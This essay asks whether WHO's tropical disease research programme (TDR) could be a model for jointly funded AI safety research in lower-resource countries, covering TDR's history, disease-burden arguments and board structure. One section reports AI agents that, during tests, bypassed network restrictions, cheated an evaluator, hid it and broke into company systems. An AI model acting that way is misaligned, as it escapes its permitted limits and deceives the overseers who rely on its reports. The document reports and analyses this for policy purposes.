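# The WHO tropical disease research programme (TDR) as a model for AI safety research in lower-resource countries

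## What TDR is and what a counterpart for AI safety would do

The Special Programme for Research and Training in Tropical Diseases (TDR) is an international research programme on infectious diseases that mainly affect poor people. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs it from Geneva. The UN Children's Fund (UNICEF), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the World Bank co-sponsor it, so they own it jointly with WHO and have permanent seats on its board. Since the 1970s, TDR has funded research on new drugs and other tools against these diseases, as well as the training of scientists in affected countries.

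AI safety research is the study of how to test, understand and control AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm. Most of it happens in a few rich countries, close to the companies that build the most capable systems, although people almost everywhere now use those systems. Lower-resource countries have little money, computing power or specialised staff for AI research. Could several international bodies jointly fund independent safety research there, meaning research that AI companies do not control, as TDR's co-sponsors do for tropical diseases? Whether this would work depends a good deal on what TDR was for and how it came about.

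### Why WHO wanted such a programme

Drug companies recover the cost of developing a drug by selling it. Most people with river blindness or sleeping sickness had little money for medicine, and their governments had not much more. *What Have We Learned from 40 Years of Supporting Research* (Reeder and Guth, 2015) reports that by the 1970s companies therefore saw little reason to invest in drugs for such markets, and that donor-driven disease-control campaigns in poorer countries had produced mixed results.

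Scientists in industrialised countries did most of the research on these diseases in the 1970s, and very few international programmes helped endemic countries to do their own, according to Ogundahunsi, Vahedi and colleagues (2015), in *Strengthening Research Capacity*. (An endemic country is one where a disease is constantly present; TDR's own term is "disease-endemic country".) Training more scientists would not have changed this by itself. In October 1975 a Professor Thairu, who was advising WHO, told a meeting of donors that most research scientists at the University of Nairobi had trained in sophisticated laboratories abroad. To keep their reputations, they had to go on working on problems that interested journals in the developed world. On his account, local scientists would keep choosing those problems unless somebody also paid for work on local ones. The minutes are in the World Bank's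 *Background Materials for Bank Participation in Tropical Disease Research*, an archive folder.

WHO had come to a similar view in stages. Litsios (2008) records in *The Third Ten Years of the World Health Organization* that in May 1973 its Director-General, Marcolino Candau, spoke of WHO's ability to "stimulate research in fields not of interest to the rich countries" and gave parasitic diseases as his example. In January 1974 Thomas Lambo, by then Deputy Director-General, told WHO's Executive Board that the most pressing need was research capacity in developing countries. Parasitic diseases were to be the model, since a country that had learned to research them could apply the same skills to almost any other health problem. Economic development was also part of the argument. In TDR's first public document, the heads of WHO and UNDP wrote that people in the tropics who were both sick and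 poor "are not free to choose and plan a better future" (quoted in Sommerfeld, Ramsay and colleagues, *Applied Research for Better Disease Prevention and Control*, 2015).

### From resolution to working programme

In a May 1974 resolution, the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, called tropical parasitic diseases one of the main obstacles to health and economic development in the tropics and asked WHO to do more about them with money from outside its regular budget. (Reeder and Guth date the resolution to April, but WHO Tracker's *WHA27* gives the session's dates as 7 to 23 May.) A planning group met late that year, chose six priority diseases and estimated the running cost at about $15 million a year. WHO announced the programme in a circular on 7 January 1975.

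The first plans centred on a new research institute at a hospital in Ndola, Zambia. Members of the Executive Board disliked the focus on one part of the world, and the Director-General came to worry about relying on a single centre. By the end of 1976, a network of research groups and existing laboratories had replaced the institute.

Donors were slow to fund TDR. In October 1975 WHO invited governments, foundations and agencies to Geneva, hoping to raise enough to start work on every disease, but it raised only enough for planning and pilot projects. World Bank staff, who missed the formal sessions and heard about them from WHO officials, gave one reason in a memo a week later. WHO had sent out its papers only about a week before the meeting, and they contained an elaborate research plan but nothing about what say donors would have in it. A working group spent part of 1976 on that problem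 and proposed a board on which funders, affected countries and co-sponsors would sit together. By the end of the year donors had pledged about $7.5 million for 1977, and the final total for 1977 was $11.5 million. Donors seem to have wanted a say before they would pay, though WHO also improved the scientific plans during 1976, which may explain some of the increase.

UNDP formally became a co-sponsor in 1976. Reeder and Guth date the World Bank's co-sponsorship to 1977, but the Bank signed the agreement in February 1978, and a 1979 Bank memo dates full operation from that month. UNICEF did not join until 2003. The Joint Coordinating Board, TDR's highest governing body, first met in December 1978. The programme then grew quickly. According to the memo, by November 1979 TDR had funded more than 600 projects in over 66 countries, and more than half of the awards had gone to scientists in developing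 countries. The memo still gave 20 years or more as the expected time for some of the goals.

Writers disagree about TDR's age because it was set up over several years. Reeder (2024), in *Decolonizing Health Research*, written when he was TDR's director, counts from the 1974 resolution. WHO's *NTDs milestones through the years* (2023) and Gomes and Kuesel's *From Bright Ideas to Tools* (2015) use 1975, the year the circular went out. Hotez (2008), in *Tropical Diseases Research*, uses 1978, the year of the agreement and the first board meeting. Only Reeder and Guth's statement that TDR was "in operation" by November 1974 is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, because Litsios's history describes only a planning group at work then.

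TDR did not have all its working parts until 1978, nearly four years after the resolution. That date is probably the most useful one for anyone thinking of copying the programme, because several generations of AI models would be released and replaced in that time.

### Eight diseases and two objectives

TDR began with eight diseases:

- malaria
- leprosy
- schistosomiasis, an infection with worms that people catch from fresh water
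- leishmaniasis, which sandflies spread
- onchocerciasis, or river blindness
- lymphatic filariasis, which can cause the gross swelling known as elephantiasis
- Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America
- human African trypanosomiasis, or sleeping sickness

Some accounts, including the early planning papers, list six diseases because they group related infections. They count river blindness and lymphatic filariasis together as filarial infections, and Chagas disease and sleeping sickness together as forms of trypanosomiasis.

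The planners chose these diseases partly for the number of people affected and partly because they thought the diseases were related enough that research progress on one might help with another. Litsios notes that leishmaniasis affected fewer people than the others, but its parasite was easy to handle in the laboratory, and the body cells involved also play a part in leprosy, trypanosomiasis and malaria. A drug that worked against leishmaniasis might therefore lead to drugs for the other three. TDR added tuberculosis and dengue to the list in 1999 (Daar, Whyte and colleagues, *TDR Thirty Years On*, 2008), and in 2007 its board adopted a strategy for "infectious diseases of poverty" in general.

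The circular of January 1975 gave the programme two goals, which TDR still has in some form. The first was to develop new ways of preventing, diagnosing and treating the diseases, and the second was to train scientists and technicians in the fields that this work needed. TDR came to call the second goal research capacity strengthening. It means building the ability of people and institutions in a country to choose, carry out and use their own research, which takes laboratories, salaries and posts for people to come home to, as well as courses and degrees.

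The two goals were supposed to support each other. A new drug for sleeping sickness has to be tested in people who have the disease, so the developers of new tools needed capable researchers in endemic countries. Those researchers needed real projects to work on. Comlan Quenum, WHO's regional director for Africa, told the donors in 1975 that research in well-equipped countries was nothing new, and that the programme was original because it would do the research where the problems were.

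The two goals, however, competed for money. Daar and colleagues, who independently reviewed TDR in 2005 and 2006 and interviewed over 250 people, found that funding for research and product development had grown while funding for capacity strengthening had stagnated. TDR had tried to fold training into its product work, but the reviewers judged this ineffective. An AI programme with the same two goals could expect the same competition, because a new test or safeguard is easier to show to a funder than a research group that may do good work in ten years.

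### TDR today

TDR has largely moved on from inventing products, according to its strategy for 2024–2029 (TDR, 2023). Since 2012 it has put more weight on implementation research, the study of why treatments that already work fail to reach people and what would get them there. In 2021, for example, only 36% of people with drug-resistant tuberculosis had access to treatment. The strategy covers four problems: epidemics, the control and elimination of diseases of poverty, the effects of climate change on health, and resistance to drugs and insecticides. TDR addresses them by supporting research, training researchers and health workers, and working with governments and other health bodies. In Sierra Leone, Amara Leno, a livestock official who had taken a TDR-coordinated course, found that the country's data on antimicrobial use in farm animals were badly incomplete. The livestock ministry and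 the UN's food agency responded by introducing compulsory weekly reporting and providing training, tablet computers and motorbikes. A year later the share of districts that sent in data had risen from 3% to 100%. The motorbikes presumably helped, but without Leno's study, officials might not have known what to fix.

### What AI safety researchers do

A modern AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. An automatic training process, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers using enormous amounts of text and other data. Much of AI safety research exists because nobody can tell what a model will do simply by reading its numbers.

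Some of the work is testing what a model can do and what it will do under pressure, such as whether it gives useful help to someone who wants to make a weapon or misleads its user to finish a task. Researchers may make the same dangerous request in English and then in Hausa, because a model that refuses in one language may comply in another. This risk is greatest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training a model.

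Other researchers study why models behave as they do. They look for patterns in the numbers inside a model that correspond to a concept or a plan, or they run controlled experiments on its behaviour, such as checking whether it acts differently when there are signs that someone is testing it.

AI safety research also includes designing safeguards, such as training methods that make a model refuse harmful requests, monitoring systems that flag suspicious actions, and rules about what an AI system may do without human approval.

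Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Nearly all are in the United States, like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or in China, like Alibaba and DeepSeek. What researchers can study depends a lot on their relationship to these companies. Anyone who can send a model questions can do a fair amount of testing, but looking inside a model requires its weights, which many developers keep secret for their best models. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a university in Accra or Dhaka could study its internals, given enough computing power.

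### The counterpart

An AI counterpart to TDR would have two similar objectives, to develop new tests and safeguards and to build up research groups in lower-resource countries. The commercial gap exists in AI too, but it is different. Drug companies largely ignored sleeping sickness, whereas frontier developers do a good deal of safety research on their own models. However, they have less reason to test a model in a language that few paying customers speak, and outsiders have no particular reason to take a company's word about its own product. AI also has no obvious equivalent of an endemic country, since the same model is available in Lagos and in London.

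At the 1975 meeting, Adetokunbo Lucas, a Nigerian professor who became TDR's director the following year, sorted health research into four levels. These levels help to clarify what a joint programme would be for, and the table gives a rough AI equivalent for each.

| Lucas's level of research | Who should run it, in his view | Rough equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the health problems of an area | National programmes | Finding out which harms from AI occur in a country |
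| Working out how best to apply known methods | National programmes | Adapting existing tests and safeguards to local languages and uses |
| Developing new tools for control | An international programme | Designing new tests and safeguards |
| Fundamental research on host, parasite and vector | An international programme | Studying how models work inside |

Lucas gave the work in the lower half of the table to an international programme because of the resources it needed and because its results would matter across borders. Both reasons apply to AI, perhaps more strongly. But TDR has since moved towards working out how to apply known methods, which Lucas had wanted to leave to individual countries. He could take for granted a body like the Nigerian Medical Research Council, of which he was a member. Few lower-resource countries have anything comparable for AI safety, so a counterpart to TDR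 might have to start with the national tasks.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a TDR-like body for AI, although an obscure one may exist, so comparing TDR with AI safety tests an idea rather than an existing plan. The nearest counterpart is probably the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched at a summit in India in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) covers the launch, where Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, argued that AI is spreading fast through critical sectors in countries whose institutions have little capacity to deal with it. Lambo made a similar case for research capacity in 1974, but a network of organisations is quite different from a fund that intergovernmental bodies own together.

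Some small-scale training also exists. Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* is a funding appeal for a programme whose team includes the director of AI Safety South Africa. A place costs around $20,500, and at the time of the appeal the organisers had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more. Six places come to about $123,000, while TDR had $11.5 million for 1977, the year before it was fully running.

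## The disease-burden argument and where it fails for AI

The usual case for TDR starts from disease burden, the health that a population loses to a disease through early death and illness. The argument has five premises:

1. The harm falls in places that one can point to on a map.
2. The people harmed cannot pay for remedies, so companies do not develop them.
3. Some of the research can only happen where the disease is, or goes better there.
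4. Institutions in those places can put the results to use.
5. Researchers can count the harm, so a programme can set priorities and check whether it is succeeding.

If all of these premises are true, it makes sense to pool money internationally and spend much of it on research in endemic countries. The conclusion changes if any one of them is false. If patients could pay, companies would do the research. If the research went equally well anywhere, donors could give all the money to a good laboratory in Basel. If a fund could not measure the harm from each disease, it would have trouble explaining why it chose leprosy over dengue.

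### How the argument works for tropical diseases

In 2000 Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Director-General of WHO, gave TDR's board figures comparing the poorest fifth of the world's people with the richest fifth. If the poorest had the same death rates as the richest people of their age and sex, deaths from tuberculosis would fall by 97.5%, deaths from malaria by 99.6% and deaths from TDR's other diseases by 99.9%.

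Deaths are only part of the burden, since river blindness, for example, takes away people's sight without usually killing them. The common unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. It has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the additional years that each person who died could have expected to live. Years lived with disability are the number of people who are ill, multiplied by how long they are ill and by a severity weight that runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

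Suppose a fever kills 100 people in a country in one year, each 40 years early, for a total of 4,000 years of life lost. Another 10,000 people have the fever for half a year each and recover. With a severity weight of 0.2, they add 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1,000 years lived with disability, so the fever's burden is 5,000 DALYs. In the same country, 50,000 people have back pain all year, with a weight of 0.1. Nobody dies of it, but its burden is also 5,000 DALYs. If funders spend $50,000 a year on fever research and $500,000 on back pain research, the fever gets $10 per DALY and back pain gets $100, so by this measure funders are neglecting the fever.

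The real gap is about as large. *Poverty-related and neglected diseases* (von Philipsborn, Steinbeis and colleagues, 2015) compared research spending with burden for 26 diseases, including all eight on TDR's first list. These diseases caused 13.8% of the world's disease burden in 2010 but received 1.34% of the world's spending on health research between 2008 and 2012, about $3.6 billion a year out of $266 billion. That came to roughly $10 per DALY, against an average of $107 for all diseases. Some gap was bound to appear, though not necessarily a tenfold one, because the diseases came from a survey that covers only those with too small a market to attract industry.

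Funding per DALY can be misleading, however. Head and colleagues (2020), in *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries*, ranked 34 infectious diseases by this measure. Sleeping sickness came first with $9,740 per DALY, malaria had $125, and syphilis and scabies came last with $9. (They divided 18 years of funding by one year's burden, so these figures are not comparable with von Philipsborn's.) Sleeping sickness ranked so high partly because it had become rare by 2017. Any disease that has been nearly eliminated will look overfunded by this measure. Burden estimates may also be uncertain. *Global burden associated with 85 pathogens in 2019* puts syphilis at 9.5 million DALYs, with a range from 3.0 to 19.4 million.

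Research funding has never closely matched disease burden, even among the diseases of poor countries. According to *Neglected Disease Research and Development*, a survey of spending, HIV, tuberculosis and malaria accounted for 125 million DALYs in these countries in 2004 and received nearly 80% of the money for neglected diseases. Pneumonia and diarrhoeal illnesses accounted for 165 million DALYs and received less than 6%. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, studied published papers and found that the mismatch between research and burden halved between 1999 and 2019. They then recalculated it as if research priorities had stayed the same after 1999, and got almost the same result. The mismatch shrank because the pattern of disease moved closer to the pattern of research, while researchers' priorities hardly changed.

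There is also a philosophical objection to dividing research money in proportion to suffering. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, notes that back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs in 2019, while malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. A strictly proportional rule would give back and neck pain nearly as much money as malaria and tuberculosis combined, even though malaria, unlike back pain, kills children. The rule also ignores how much useful research would cost, and burden statistics tend to leave out distant causes of illness such as poverty.

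These doubts don't undermine the case for TDR, because a tenfold gap allows for a lot of error. They matter more for AI, where nobody has even a first estimate.

### Harms from local use of AI

Some harms come from the way people use AI in a particular place. For example, a fraudster clones a voice to ask a grandmother for money, a welfare office's software cuts off people who qualify for help, or a health chatbot misreads a question in Hausa. Frontier risks come from the most capable models. They include loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct or stop an AI system, large cyberattacks, and the use of AI to make biological weapons. These categories overlap because the fraudster may well be using a frontier model, but the strength of the burden argument differs greatly between them.

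| Premise | TDR's diseases | Harms of local use | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm falls in identifiable places | Yes | Often, but in rich countries too | No |
| Those harmed cannot pay, so companies do not act | Yes | In part | No |
| Research goes better where the harm is | Yes, above all for trials | Yes | Rarely |
| Local institutions can use the results | Where health systems work | Often | Mainly for defence |
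| Researchers can count the harm | Roughly | In principle | No |

When AI is used locally, it is often possible to tell where the harm fell. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of AI policy in Africa, mention altered audio clips that helped to inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. They also cite attempts to use AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. But AI is misused in similar ways in rich countries. The top category in a WHO classification used by von Philipsborn and colleagues covers diseases that cause more than 35 times as many DALYs per head in poorer countries as in rich ones. Malaria easily meets that threshold. Nobody seems to have calculated such a ratio for AI fraud, and a figure anywhere near 35 would be surprising.

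The market also fails less completely than it did for sleeping sickness. Developers may neglect small languages, but banks lose money and customers to fraud, so they will probably pay for some protection even in a poor country.

The case for doing the research locally is better. Someone judging a chatbot's advice to a pregnant woman in northern Nigeria has to know what words she would use and which drugs her clinic stocks. Researchers have already measured safety gaps between languages from a distance, and a translator in California could catch some of the mistakes, but people working remotely would find it harder to know which drugs the clinic has.

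Public institutions could also use the results. A central bank can make banks delay large transfers, and a ministry can refuse to buy a system that fails a test. But it is unclear how many ministries could run such a test or interpret the results. Iluobe and Selvan suspect that the safety language in African AI strategies goes beyond what the institutions behind them can carry out. Tropical disease research has the same problem, since weak health systems limit how much good a new drug can do.

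Counting the harm from AI is possible but hard. Stolen savings, a wrongly stopped pension and a bad medical answer have no common unit, so somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each. Blame is also hard to divide. If a cloned voice helps to empty an account, the bank's weak checks may have contributed as much as the AI model. Wang's complaint about distant causes applies here almost unchanged. Still, a country could start by surveying fraud victims, and its government would probably learn more than it knows now.

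*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that nobody has the job of monitoring harms from ordinary AI use in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). It looks at the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies whose budgets average about $10 million. Their task is to monitor frontier models, so these harms fall outside it. The paper counts only two of the network's eleven members, Kenya and Singapore, as part of the Global South. If the paper is right about the mandates, this gap is much like the one that TDR's founders saw.

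### Frontier risks begin in a few countries

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes incidents during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No human directed the individual steps. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who come from all regions of the world.

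Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's press release for the brief, quotes him.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute this reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and pushed ordinary legal liability aside. The panel concedes part of this in its press release, which gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it worries more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The dispute makes little difference to the burden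 argument, because on either reading the trouble started at a developer and a research group in Dhaka could not have prevented it.

It is also impossible to say where the harm from a worse incident would fall. The panel warns that a local failure could spread across national borders, and an agent that escaped control in California could damage computers in Lagos or London. If frontier risks are endemic anywhere, it is in the United States and China, which already have plenty of researchers.

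One can try to rescue the claim about place by asking who is most vulnerable, wherever the trouble starts. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, do this with systems that would match or outdo people at most economically useful work. They describe six dangers:

- a harsher economy
- more damaging armed conflict
- lasting authoritarian rule
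- manipulation on a new scale
- deeper cultural subordination
- a catastrophe caused by AI that does not act on human values

They tie the first five to existing weaknesses. For instance, many poorer countries sell cheap labour to the rest of the world. If AI can do the work of a call centre, companies in rich countries may bring that work home and automate it. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) also argues that some AI risks fall disproportionately on less developed countries.

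Vulnerability to AI harms is a good reason for governments in the Global South to take an interest in frontier AI, which is mainly what Abungu and colleagues want. It is a weaker reason to put safety research there, because a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction would affect everyone, and safety testing would not restore call-centre jobs lost to AI. Vulnerability is a better reason for research on defence, such as how a hospital in Kampala could keep running after a cyberattack. That research would have to deal with the hospital's own computers and power supply, and the hospital could use the results without any AI developer's permission.

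### Safety research has wealthy buyers

Unlike people with river blindness, who could not pay for research, the people threatened by frontier AI include some of the richest in the world, and several of them already pay for it. A July 2026 digest of donors, the *ai safety funder bulletin*, reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025. The total had reached $266 million by June 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, planned to give away up to $100 million in 2026, although its causes also include animal welfare. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments that a single research group obtained in one year. Frontier developers also spend their own money on safety.

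Frontier AI risk looks more like COVID-19 than malaria in that it threatens rich countries too. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that the share of disease research on respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the category that includes COVID-19, rose from 3% in 2019 to 12–14% in 2020 and 2021. Scientists had barely adjusted their research to two decades of change in other diseases, but they responded within months when a disease threatened rich countries as well.

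Markets may still supply too little safety research, even when the beneficiaries are rich. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company bears the whole cost of a safety measure, while the benefits spread to people who pay nothing. But this is a different failure from the one TDR dealt with. The remedy is to make the beneficiaries share the cost, and the research they fund could be done in San Francisco rather than in a lower-resource country.

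Funding is also distributed very unevenly. The six African fellowships that Manifund's appeal had covered came to about $123,000, a tiny fraction of Longview's total. Some of the places where people could work on AI safety still look neglected, even though the subject as a whole no longer looks especially so.

### Counting a harm that has not happened

A programme could try to compare frontier risks with local harms by their expected loss, which is the size of each harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that bad answers from health chatbots cause 20,000 DALYs a year in one country. An outbreak that someone started with help from AI would cause 10 million DALYs there, but nobody knows how likely one is. Suppose also that funders spend $1 million a year on research into each problem.

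| Problem | Expected loss per year | Research money per expected DALY |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot errors | 20,000 DALYs | $50 |
| Outbreak, at a yearly probability of 0.1% | 10,000 DALYs | $100 |
| Outbreak, at a yearly probability of 1% | 100,000 DALYs | $10 |

Funders are neglecting the outbreak if its probability is above 0.2%, and the chatbots if it is below. Informed people can easily disagree by a factor of ten about such a number, so one might put it at 0.1% and another at 1%. Estimates of the burden of syphilis also vary, by a factor of about six, but more blood tests would narrow that range, whereas fieldwork cannot narrow the range for an event that has never happened.

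The UN panel's brief gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, writes in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that global risk management still has "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns, however, that clear evidence may arrive only after it is too late to use. A programme that funded research only in proportion to observed burden would fund no work on a catastrophe until after it had happened.

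It would also be hard to tell whether an AI safety programme had worked. Researchers can measure a fall in malaria deaths, even if they disagree about what caused it. Ten years without an AI catastrophe might mean that the research was effective or that the danger was small.

### Arguments that could replace disease burden

At least four arguments that don't depend on counting harm could support a programme. Each has to justify both having countries fund AI safety research together and doing some of that research in lower-resource countries.

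Independence from developers is a reason for joint funding. Companies have an interest in favourable results, so somebody else should check their work. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a body to watch for signs of AI loss of control, funded by donors with no ties to the companies it monitors. It treats company money that comes through a foundation as just as suspect as direct payment. This is a demanding standard, since one of the large new funders in the *ai safety funder bulletin* is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. A fund controlled by several governments and international agencies could meet the standard more easily, though governments have interests of their own. But the need for independence does not settle where the work should be done, because a researcher in Oslo or Toronto can be as independent as one in Accra.

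The public-good argument has a similar limit. Nobody can be kept from using a public good, such as a stable climate, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Brundtland applied the idea to health in her speech to TDR's board, saying that WHO must argue "the case for global public goods". Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $30 million, yet no country would pay for it alone, and each would like the others to do so. If one large country stood to gain $12 million, it would pay the full $10 million, and the others could benefit without paying.

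Blomquist and colleagues think that AI safety has many features of a public good, but that the means of producing it often do not. Two teams cannot use the same chips at the same moment, skilled people are scarce, and a government may keep a useful technique secret to stay ahead of its rivals. For knowledge that everyone can share, the public-good argument implies that whoever can produce it best at the lowest cost should do so, and for many frontier problems that will be a group that already has chips and experienced staff. But hardly anyone outside West Africa would gain from a test for fraud in Hausa, so no large country has a reason to pay for it alone, and West Africans would wait a long time for someone else to provide it.

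The legitimacy argument is that people who live with the consequences of AI should have some say in what counts as safe, and that they may distrust findings that come only from the countries that build it. *Signals in the Noise* extends this to funding, arguing that a monitoring body whose funders are all in the countries that already dominate AI would reproduce an existing divide. The UN panel partly meets the concern, since its members come from every region. But this kind of representation does not require a research programme, because a government can send a delegate without funding any research.

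Research helps a country's delegates say something useful on international panels. A panel that reviews the world's evidence can only review what somebody has studied. If nearly all the studies come from a few rich countries, members from elsewhere will spend their time commenting on other people's questions. Lambo made a similar case for research capacity in 1974. This is a reason to build research groups, but it is little help in deciding how many to build or how large they should be.

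The argument from coverage is that developers and rich-country institutes leave places, languages and uses untested. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, notes that widely used tests of AI models rely heavily on American law, history and culture. She also says that African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences. Developers could fill part of the gap by paying local contractors to translate their tests. But developers would still choose what to test and publish, and a contractor who leaves after three weeks will not notice if a welfare system starts to fail six months later.

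Coverage matters for frontier risks as well. The UN panel's brief says that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Criminals may test an attack on small banks in one country before using it on large banks elsewhere, so a good observer in the first country is useful to everyone. But the agents at OpenAI misbehaved during the company's own training and tests, so outside observers, however many countries they covered, would have learned nothing until OpenAI or Hugging Face disclosed it.

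Of the four arguments, coverage is the best reason to put research in lower-resource countries, because what needs studying is there, and independence is the best reason to have a joint fund pay for it. Together they support a narrower programme than the burden argument would have. This programme would test AI where people use it, watch for incidents, and study how local institutions can protect themselves. Most research on the inner workings of the newest models would stay elsewhere.

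### Who would still object

Some people think safety work should be done near the frontier, and Blomquist and colleagues make points that support this view, although they do not take it themselves. Some safety measures require advanced capabilities, and others improve a model's capabilities, so spreading the work widely could also spread abilities with military uses. Treating safety as everybody's job might also leave developers with too little responsibility. The argument seems largely right for loss of control. Even the independent investigation of the OpenAI incident was done by METR, a US evaluation organisation with long experience of such models. The argument is much weaker for welfare software in Zambia, where being close to San Francisco does not help.

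Others would put access to AI and economic development first. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity. Most African governments are more enthusiastic about AI. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and official statements from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. All 13 national strategies heavily emphasize development. The researchers rated only Nigeria's and Morocco's "high" on safety, and rated six "low". They coded what governments chose to publish and did not measure spending. Even so, the documents are hard to read as an appeal for safety research.

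One explanation is that safety is a luxury that governments pay for after schools and clinics. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already happening, and that large technology companies help shape what governments regard as urgent. Their reply is convincing for harms from local use of AI. A health ministry that buys a chatbot needs to know whether it works, and finding out is part of the country's development. The reply is less convincing for frontier risks, because a government that still has children to vaccinate can reasonably ask richer countries to deal with a danger they are creating.

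This objection also affects what a programme would have to offer. In his foreword, Vaishnaw ties safety for India and the Global South to open models and fair access to computing power and data. A fund that offered tests and warnings but no such access might attract few governments.

Others want the global majority (people in Africa, Asia, Latin America and similar regions) to define safety for themselves. Okolo argues that debate has concentrated on speculative threats to human existence and played down current harms. She wants tests that draw on local knowledge, such as West African school examinations. On this view, a TDR for AI would go wrong from the start if its founders brought a list of risks from London or San Francisco and asked for local help.

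That warning seems fair, but the global majority does not hold a single opinion. Abungu and colleagues argue that general concern about AI is not enough, and that people who care about the Global South should try to influence how companies develop the most capable systems. Both lead authors have worked with the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa. An African board member who agreed with Abungu and colleagues would vote differently from one who agreed with Okolo. A programme would need some way to settle such disagreements without a common measure like the DALY.

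TDR faced a version of this problem. According to *Two Years after the Fourth External Review* (Ridley, Ndumbe and Korte, 2008), the external reviewers who reported in 2006 wanted TDR to think less about "neglected diseases" and more about "needy populations". Under the 2007 strategy for "infectious diseases of poverty", TDR relied less on its list of diseases and was supposed to choose research that poor populations needed, that other organisations were failing to provide, and that TDR was well placed to help with.

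An AI programme could ask the same questions without first adding up a global burden. In Ghana, it might decide to test how well chatbots handle medical questions in Twi, if no developer had published such a test. It would usually find that somebody else was better placed to do the internal study of a new frontier model. TDR had chosen its work by disease for about three decades before it changed its method, and by then it had a board, a staff and a record to judge by. A new AI programme would have to use this looser method from its first day, so its board would have to make more decisions that critics could dispute.

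## Co-sponsors, the governing board and neutrality

People who dislike a funding decision may still accept it if they trust how the board reached it. At TDR, several bodies share responsibility for decisions, and most of them contributed to the strategy that the board adopted in 2007.

### How TDR makes a decision

Each line of TDR's research has an expert advisory committee, called a scientific working group in the programme's early years. The Scientific and Technical Advisory Committee reviews the whole programme once a year, advises the director and reports to the Joint Coordinating Board. The board, which also meets once a year, sets the budget and approves the strategy. Between board meetings, a Standing Committee of the four co-sponsors deals with strategy and management. In 2008 the chairs of the board and the advisory committee also attended its meetings, along with one representative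 of a developed country and one of a developing country. WHO, as executing agency, employs the staff who carry out the strategy.

The 2007 strategy began in 2004, when the board requested the external review that Daar and colleagues carried out. Ridley and colleagues list what followed. The advisory committee commented on the reviewers' preliminary report in February 2006, and the Standing Committee did so in March. In June the board discussed the final report and both committees' comments, and gave guidance for a new strategy. TDR consulted outsiders on a draft, and the advisory committee checked it. At a special meeting in October, board members suggested changes and asked for a business plan. The advisory committee reviewed that plan in February 2007, the Standing Committee reviewed it in March, and the board approved it in June. WHO began carrying out the plan in January 2008, 20 months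 after the reviewers finished.

Scientists commented before each of the board's three discussions. Governments could still overrule them, but they would have known that they were doing so.

### Who has a seat

The board has 28 seats, and members serve renewable four-year terms. The table combines TDR's rules for choosing members with the January 2026 list in TDR's *Joint Coordinating Board*.

| Category | Seats | Who chooses the members | Members in January 2026 |
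|---|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsors | 4 | Nobody; the seats are permanent | UNICEF, UNDP, World Bank, WHO |
| Governments that contribute money | 12 | The contributors | Belgium, China, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom; Germany with Luxembourg; India with Thailand; Panama with Spain; one seat vacant |
| Governments of affected countries, or of countries that give scientific support | 6 | WHO's regional committees | Bangladesh, Equatorial Guinea, Guatemala, Kyrgyzstan, Morocco, South Korea |
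| Other partners | 6 | The board itself | Burkina Faso, Cuba, Sri Lanka, Zambia, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, Fiocruz |

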